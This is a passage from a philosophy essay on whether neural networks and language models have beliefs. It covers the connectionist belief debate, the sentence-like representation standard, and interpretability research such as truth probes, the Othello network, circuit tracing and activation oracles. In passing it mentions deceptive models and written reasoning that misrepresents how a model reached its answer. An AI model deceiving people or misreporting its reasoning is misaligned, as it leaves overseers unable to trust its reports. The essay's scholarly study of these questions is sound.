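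Stich later gave up this step of the argument. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he considers the rule that a word refers to nothing unless almost everything the theory says about its object is true. Since all theories contain some errors, a strict version would imply that hardly anything exists. William Lycan had suggested instead that "belief" refers to some kind of inner state that science will identify, however wrong we are about it now. By that rule, phlogiston might exist, because the word might refer to oxygen. Stich came to think that no rule gives a definite answer in such cases, so "there are no beliefs" is very likely neither true nor false.

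### Beliefs as patterns of activity

Other replies try to find separate beliefs inside the network. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units reach 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent of full activity. Each proposition produces its own pattern, and several people, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, suggested that these patterns could be the separate beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that people keep their beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them. A person has a vast number of beliefs at once, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. Network A also produces a pattern for "Fish have legs", which it classifies as false, so producing a pattern for a sentence isn't enough to count as accepting it.

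Patterns of activity help distinguish Alice's two reasons. If the pattern for the assistant occurred when she decided to go, and the pattern for the e-mails did not, it is natural to say that she went because of the assistant. But the patterns don't account for her still believing at that moment that she could send e-mails from her office. Egan suggests explaining active beliefs by the current pattern and lasting ones by the network's connection strengths and learning history. She adds that classical theories have a similar gap, because they have not explained how beliefs without a stored sentence affect thinking.

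### Beliefs as dispositions

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a lasting belief might be a disposition to produce a pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when no water is nearby, and a network can likewise be disposed to respond to "Dogs have fur" while doing something else. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last but deny that they are separate, because the same weights underlie all of them. They see no way to make sense of the claim that Alice's disposition concerning the e-mails did, or did not, help produce her response to the thought of her assistant.

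Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, take the argument against separate beliefs to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, so is every other representation they encode. They describe a network in which this is false. Egan reports that one can also add or delete a single distributed representation in their network.

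Two weights are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose one unit in Alice's brain sends her to the office if the weighted sum of its inputs is above 0.5. Thinking of the assistant gives the unit the inputs (1, 1), and thinking of the e-mails gives it (1, −1).

| Reasons stored | Weights | Total for the assistant | Total for the e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant only | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
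| E-mails only | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 |

The weights in the bottom row are the sums of those above, so each weight helps store both reasons. Yet Alice could lose either reason without changing how she responds to the other. If she thinks only of the assistant, both weights are in use, but the stored reason about the e-mails has no effect because it contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If she thinks of both, the inputs add up to (2, 0), and the assistant contributes 3 to the total while the e-mails contribute 1. In this network, acting on either reason alone therefore differs from acting on both.

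This works for the same reason as tensor products with perpendicular roles. We can't divide Network A's answers as neatly into one contribution per proposition, because its inputs overlap and its hidden units respond nonlinearly. A critic could say that the two reasons are not truly distributed, since each has its own direction in the space of possible weights. But this objection requires "distributed" to mean more than storage in shared connections, and then evidence that memories share connections would not show that beliefs fail to be separate.

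### What would have happened otherwise

Andy Clark tried to identify the active belief without finding a separate part of the network for it. Stich reports that Clark proposed that a belief causes an action if the person would not have performed the action without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing there was a crash, but she would still have phoned without believing that cats have fur.

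This test gives the wrong result for Alice. If she had not believed that her assistant was in, she might have remembered the e-mails and gone anyway. In that case, the belief about the assistant would fail the test even though it was the one that caused her to go. Stich raises this objection using the example of a detective who has two sufficient grounds for the same conclusion, and he points out that such cases are common.

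Clark could instead ask what Alice would have done if she had lacked the belief about her assistant and had still not thought of the e-mails. That question gives the right answer, but it requires a way to tell whether the belief about the e-mails was active, which patterns of activity could provide. The most promising reply to Ramsey and colleagues therefore combines two of the proposals. Lasting beliefs are dispositions stored in the weights, and a belief is active when its disposition helps produce the current pattern of activity.

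Smolensky's later reply, *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*, is subtitled *A Case for Belief*. A projectable predicate is one that can appear in general laws. Everyday psychology treats "believes that dogs have fur" as such a predicate, but Ramsey and colleagues held that the networks storing this information have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. One possible reply is geometrical. Networks A and B each have 73 adjustable numbers, so each is a point in a space of 73 dimensions. The networks that accept "Dogs have fur" fill a definite region of that space, however much their individual weights differ. But we define this region by the answer its networks give, so belonging to it does little to explain that answer. The reply also doesn't help with Alice, who has both beliefs and so would be in both regions.

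### Beliefs without separate inner states

Some philosophers deny that everyday psychology requires separate inner states. Bogdan (2015) argues that everyday psychology is a social practice of sharing information about people and does not assume any particular design of the mind. Corbí (1993) denies that everyday beliefs are basically discrete. On Daniel Dennett's interpretive view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dispositional accounts identify beliefs with patterns in what a person would do, say and think.

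On such views, the difference between Alice's two reasons might show up in her wider behaviour. If she set out because of the assistant, she will look for him first, and she will probably turn back if he phones to say he is at home, unless the call reminds her of the e-mails. We often work out someone's reason this way. But suppose she twists her ankle and never gets there. If one reason was still the real one, something in her at the time must have made it the real one. A defender of these views can say that this was her disposition to act in certain ways next, or accept that sometimes there is no answer as to which reason was the real one.

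People's confidence in their own reasons is a poor guide here. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Still, the experimenters could identify the influence of position, so questions about what moved someone may still have answers.

Clark later moved closer to Dennett. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark came to reject the idea that everyday psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. This avoids the problem about Alice, but it gives up the ordinary thought that her belief about the assistant took her to the office. Clark also required believers to be able to recognize their own past mistakes in applying a concept, partly to exclude robots that merely look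 up responses in an enormous table. Stich objected that this requirement would mean his cat has no beliefs.

Egan's position is easier to accept because it treats beliefs as causes without requiring each to be a separate structure in the underlying network. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which can have a distinct effect on the body even if biochemistry does not treat its chemical structure as a distinct unit. The example is unfortunate, because biochemists have traced the disease to a single changed letter of DNA. Alice's two weights illustrate the point better, since neither reason has its own weight but each has its own effect.

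*Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* is Stich and Ted Warfield's reply to Clark and Smolensky. In his review, Stich mentions that he and Warfield doubted that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them. If it does, he adds, philosophers need experiments to find out what people think. This undercuts both defences that rely on a modest reading of everyday psychology and the first premise of the argument he made with Ramsey and Garon.

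### Separateness and the brain

Separateness is a weaker requirement on a belief's format than sentence structure. For example, Ann could have a row of lamps in her window, each with its own message. She could switch on any lamp by itself, and each could have its own effect on her friend, even though a lamp whose message is about John and Mary has no parts that stand for them.

However, sentence structure does not guarantee separateness. Suppose Ann's brain stored "John called Mary" and "Sue called Tom" by adding their tensor products together in the same units. Reading the result with the caller vector would return John plus Sue, and nothing would show which of them called Mary. Classical symbol systems avoid this because they can write and erase each sentence individually. Separateness is therefore a weaker requirement than the classical version of the sentence standard. But a brain could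 meet the representational version while thinking and still not store its beliefs separately.

Some evidence suggests that brains keep memories separate. Henry will remember where the keys are after we tell him once, whereas Network A would need retraining. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus quickly stores new experiences in patterns that overlap very little, while the cortex learns slowly through shared connections. If they are right, a new belief might start out quite separate and become less so over time.

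In 2018 Kareem Abdou and colleagues tested more directly whether memories can be separate, using mice that had learned to fear two sounds. The two memories shared neurons in the amygdala, but weakening the connections specific to one memory impaired only that memory. So brains can store memories in overlapping groups of neurons and still lose them one at a time. But a mouse's fear of a sound is much simpler than Alice's belief that her assistant is in, and the experiment did not involve choosing between two reasons. To test such a choice in people, researchers would need to identify the neural activity for each reason, see which occurred as the person decided, and ideally suppress one to see whether the decision changed.

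Nobody has shown that human beliefs are separate in this full sense. But the case against step 5 also requires evidence that they are not, and a reason to think that only fully separate states could count as beliefs.

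## What equal treatment would show about machines

If the parity argument succeeds, the sentence standard is false and nobody can use it to show that machines have no beliefs. But the argument gives no reason to think that any machine has beliefs. It also applies to thermostats, which have no inner sentences either. Most people would still deny that a thermostat believes anything, but they would need a different reason.

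### How much brains and language models have in common

Distributed coding is only weakly connected to belief. Ann's retinas spread information over many cells, and so does the part of her motor cortex that guides her arm, but neither has beliefs of its own. So the fact that humans have both distributed codes and beliefs gives little reason to think that language models, which also have distributed codes, have beliefs too.

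Brains and language models also differ in how they learn, which could matter to belief. Developers first adjust a model's weights so that it predicts the next token in existing text better, and later so that it produces answers that people rate highly. Neither process directly rewards getting the facts right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other end. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet it has produced people who are right about many things.

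People and models also differ in their contact with the world. Ann can ask Mary whether John called, but a model that takes only text has to rely on what people have written. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein point out that many models now take images as well and that some control robots. This difference therefore doesn't apply to all models.

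Memory may matter more. If Ann learns today that John called Mary, she will probably still believe it next week. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it doesn't carry what it learned in one conversation into the next unless its developers have added a store of notes. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do this within a conversation when they take account of what the user says. On Helton's view, a model might have short-lived beliefs about the conversation but none about the facts in its weights, because it can't revise those.

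A language model also passes information only from earlier layers to later ones as it processes a piece of text, whereas the brain has many feedback loops. It isn't clear that this matters, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. People also have needs and emotions, and they rely on their beliefs to get what they want, while a model's goals come largely from its instructions.

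Which of these differences count against machine belief depends on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Belief as whatever psychology discovers

A defender of the sentence standard can take the standard from the human case. Psychofunctionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays the role that scientific psychology discovers for it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, apply this view to belief. Like Fodor, they treat believing as a relation to a structured mental representation, and they add that the laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what the relation is. The defence of the standard would run as follows:

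1. "Belief" names whatever state plays this role in humans.
2. In humans, that state is a relation to a sentence-like representation.
3. So a machine without sentence-like representations has no beliefs, even if it behaves like a believer.

The parity argument can't refute this version of the standard by showing that humans fail it, because the standard comes from humans. If population codes implement mental sentences, people meet the standard by means of those codes. If human beliefs turn out not to be sentence-like, premise 2 is false and the standard changes to fit what psychologists find.

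Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support their view with experiments in which the form of a belief seems to make a difference. People sort a deck of cards faster and with fewer mistakes if they have to pick out the spades and clubs than if they have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same 26 cards. The natural explanation is that the second group's belief about the task contains negations, which take time to process. In another experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A "3" shown too briefly for them to notice then made them quicker to respond to "8", but an unnoticed "8" did not speed their response to "3". They seem to have drawn the inference automatically, in the direction its logical form allows.

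Other evidence concerns how beliefs change. According to dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when they meet evidence against something they believe, and they relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the task was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie but $1 was not, so people who had lied for $1 could go on thinking of themselves as good only by deciding that the task had been fun.

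Dissonance is a poor basis for defining belief. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication by 39 laboratories in which students wrote essays against their own views. Dissonance theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, but the researchers found no significant difference. In 2025 Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a language model, did show the predicted pattern. After it wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, its ratings of him shifted toward the essay's position, and they shifted further if the prompt had let it choose which essay to write. The two studies used different topics and methods, so the comparison is rough. But a model that tends to continue a text consistently, and was trained on a great deal of psychology, could produce this pattern without any discomfort.

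The deeper problem is deciding which features of human belief are essential to belief. Suppose a Martian calmly drops any opinion that the evidence contradicts. If belief required cognitive dissonance, the Martian would have no beliefs, which is hard to accept. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers calls such consequences chauvinistic and doubts that the word "belief" is so restrictive. Even if it is, he says, we can define a broader notion that applies to humans, Martians and machines.

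The psychofunctionalist defence of the standard treats "belief" like "water", as the name of one underlying kind of thing. But a sentence-like format may be only the human way of having beliefs, just as feathers are only one way to fly, so its defenders need to show that it is more than that. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't try to show this. They say in a footnote that people who explain belief by mental representations need not accept that those representations are language-like. The parity argument therefore doesn't defeat the psychofunctionalist defence, but the defence needs a further premise that its best-known recent defenders treat as optional.

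### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, rejects the whole approach. On his view, a person believes something when they have the right pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think. For example, someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will go there to make a Manhattan and be disappointed to find only rye. If enough of the pattern is present, nothing further has to be true of the person's inner workings. He objects that theories based on inner representations commit us to too much about how the mind is built.

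This view is attractive partly because it allows for borderline cases. A mother might say that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feel suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that she partly believes he smokes and partly doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that she believes both that he smokes and that he doesn't, and that these beliefs are in separate stores that guide different parts of her behaviour. They see a similar choice in his example of someone who believes that there are eight planets and would agree that there are fewer than 127. They treat whether she believed this before anyone asked as a question for experiments, because inferring an answer usually takes longer than retrieving one from memory.

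They also argue that dispositions can't explain what beliefs do. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. Likewise, they say, a disposition to go to the cabinet leads to action only when a mental event triggers it, and the best candidate for that event is the activation of a representation.

Schwitzgebel can accept this about people without accepting that belief consists in having such representations. Sugar and salt both dissolve in water, although sugar separates into whole molecules and salt into charged particles. Explaining why sugar dissolves therefore doesn't show that salt can't. Likewise, the experiments with cards and numbers are evidence about what produces the dispositions in humans, and they don't settle whether something else could produce them in a machine.

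Under dispositionalism, the format of a machine's internal representations doesn't matter, but belief is still not easy to achieve. The pattern of dispositions includes feelings, such as the disappointment at the rye, and nobody knows whether language models feel anything. A model that answers questions correctly and draws the right conclusions might match part of the pattern, and Schwitzgebel would presumably treat it as another borderline case. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also proposed a modified notion, "belief\*", that sets aside the question of consciousness.

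### Comparing machines with real people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against a bias he calls anthropofabulation, in which people define a mental capacity by its human version and exaggerate how well humans perform. Psychologists have made this mistake with animals. In some studies, children took tests on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger through Plexiglas, and researchers compared the scores as if the conditions had been the same.

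Buckner's main case involving neural networks is the complaint that they need far more training examples than people do. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 separate images a second, so a baby who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner suggests that counting this as tens of thousands of examples would be fairer than counting it as one.

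Critics of machine belief point out that a model's answers can change when a question is reworded, but so can people's. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of people who would be saved, 72% of respondents chose the programme whose outcome was certain. When the descriptions presented the same outcomes as numbers of deaths, 22% did. People also contradict themselves without noticing. The philosopher David Lewis once believed of a street and a railway that one ran north–south, the other ran east–west, and the two were parallel. Requiring complete consistency would imply that humans have no beliefs, as would requiring beliefs to be sentence-like, according to the parity argument.

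Differences of degree still matter despite this warning. It would be important if rewording changed a model's answers ten times as often as a person's, but to find out, researchers have to give both the same questions under similar conditions. Buckner also distrusts claims that a machine lacks "genuine" or "real" capacities, because critics can tighten the definitions of such words whenever a machine passes a test. Some critics, for example, have said that real learning requires being able to formally demonstrate what one has learned, which would mean that children don't really learn to walk.

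Psychofunctionalists avoid half of this bias, since they take their standard from experiments on actual people rather than from a flattering picture of them. But they still define belief by its human version. Buckner thinks this is usually a mistake, but allows exceptions for traits that really are uniquely human. He also sets aside language and the way parts combine into larger meanings, and he says that answering critics of neural networks doesn't show that the networks are like human minds. His warning is therefore a good rule for making comparisons, but it can't settle whether beliefs must be sentence-like.

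### Humans and language models on the three versions

The sentence standard could distinguish people from language models only if people met it and models didn't. The table summarizes the evidence for each version of the language of thought.

| Version | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Representational: some thoughts have sentence-like structure | Likely for thoughts that people can put into words. Unknown for stored beliefs. | Some evidence for facts given in the prompt. Unknown for facts stored in the weights. |
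| Nonclassical: sentence-like patterns undergo computations that don't act on discrete basic symbols | Plausible. Unknown how neurons bind the parts of a whole proposition. | Likely wherever a model has sentence-like structure at all. |
| Classical: thinking is computation over discrete basic symbols | No direct support from neuroscience, but not ruled out. | Unlikely in general. Unknown for networks that have learned a narrow task. |

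Some of the best evidence about models comes from work on role-filler binding. Chalmers describes a 2024 study by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who gave a model short texts about where people live. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Carol lives in Peru. One decoder finds the names in the model's activity, another finds the countries, and a third matches each name to its country. The third decoder works because the patterns for "Greg" and "Italy" share values in a particular subspace. The model therefore encodes who lives where, as well as which names and countries appear in the text.

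This is evidence of structure, but not yet of belief. A model can represent that Greg lives in Italy because that is in the prompt, just as a reader can understand that the crow surprised the moose without believing it happened.

Facts that models learn in training are a harder case. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edit affected more than one sentence. But Chalmers reports that such edits often work in only one direction. If the input began by mentioning a tower in Rome, the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Other researchers found that models trained on a fact in the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B. Newer models may do better. People also recall a fact more easily in the direction they learned it, so a fair comparison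 would measure how large the difference between directions is in both people and models.

We do not know of any row in which humans pass and language models fail. People and models may well both meet the weakest version of the standard, and both may fail the strongest. Anyone who uses the standard to deny that models have beliefs, but not that people do, needs evidence that nobody has yet provided.

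### Looking for a mark of truth

Without the sentence standard, researchers can still ask whether something inside a model functions as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why they would study this differently in a model than in a person. Researchers can find out how confident people are by paying them for honest answers. Suppose Ann reports a probability, x, that John called Mary. She gets $1 − (1 − x)² if he did and $1 − x² if he didn't. If she is 70% confident, she can expect 79 cents by reporting 70%, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain. A language model can't spend the money and may not want it, but researchers can inspect and change everything inside a model, which they can't do with Ann.

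They therefore suggest looking for an internal mark that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from claims it treats as false. Such a mark counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions.

- **Accuracy:** the mark should usually be right about simple facts that the model has had every chance to learn.
- **Coherence:** it should fit together logically. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
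- **Uniformity:** it should take the same form for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output.

None of these criteria is enough alone. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained decoders that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the training statements contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The decoders had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence has a similar weakness, because a model's internal representation of what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

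Use is the condition closest to the ordinary idea of belief. If a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, researchers can change its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation. Such tests are harder to design for beliefs than for grammar, because how a belief affects behavior depends on goals. Honest and deceptive models would both benefit from knowing the facts but would say different things.

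Treating all four conditions as requirements for belief would repeat the mistake behind the sentence standard. Nobody has shown that human brains use one uniform mark of truth for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves describe uniformity as a practical requirement, which makes a mark easier for researchers to find and use. A model without a uniform mark might still have beliefs that are hard to detect.

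Common methods of measuring a model's confidence can disagree. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, count how often it gives the same answer, or read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 75%. If it is set to always produce the most likely word, it will answer "True" every time, and the counting method will give a confidence of 100%. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but they think the evidence is inconclusive and the usual methods might fail to measure such degrees even if they exist.

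### Whether models act on what they represent

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of machine belief into whether language models represent the world and whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require.

A 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues found strong evidence of representation in a neural network. The network learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello without ever seeing the rules or a board. Using decoders, the researchers could identify from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activity that stood for a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This showed that the network used the information, which decoding alone could not show.

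In 2025 Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar for general knowledge, tracing the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use, reached its answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. It had combined two separately stored facts, as a person with two beliefs might. The researchers also found that the same internal features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, so these representations are not tied to particular words.

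The evidence about action is more mixed. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, now break a large task into parts, write the code, test it and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent edited a file because it believed the error was there and wanted the program to work. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the agent's goals come from the user, it usually has no memory of earlier sessions, and its behaviour depends on several layers of training and instructions that may conflict.

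The first complication seems the least serious. Employees also get their tasks from other people and have beliefs about how to carry them out. But an employee has goals of her own that last from one task to the next, such as keeping her job, and these make it easier to work out what she believes. It is less clear that a model has comparable goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat. If small changes in a prompt lead to very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one set of goals in light of one set of beliefs. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An agent playing chess in one conversation would want to win and have no interest in a poem written in another. This reply works only if each agent is reasonably stable for as long as it exists. Researchers could test that by rewording requests midway through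 a long task and checking whether the agent still acts on what it learned earlier.

### Keeping a log of a system's attitudes

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious project called thought logging, which would build a system that records another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since a system could have infinitely many beliefs, but a log of the most important active ones would be useful. He expects the work to take decades.

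Such a log would consist of sentences, but Chalmers says explicitly that the system it describes does not need a language of thought.

The log has to record both the content and the attitude, because it matters a great deal for safety whether an AI system expects a war or wants one. Most existing methods fall short of this. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, many of which seemed to stand for particular things. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge constantly. But a list of active features might include John, Mary and calling without indicating who called whom, or whether the model believes that the call took place. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences and often mentions goals, but it can misrepresent how the model reached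 its answer.

A method from 2026 comes closer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe activation oracles, language models trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The oracles don't require a separate decoder for every proposition, and they can detect things unlike those in their training, such as harmful tendencies a model acquired through fine-tuning.

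An oracle is a powerful decoder, though, so it might infer things from a model's activity that the model itself never inferred, which is the same problem that arose with Ann's retinas. Researchers would need to check its answers by changing that activity, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network.
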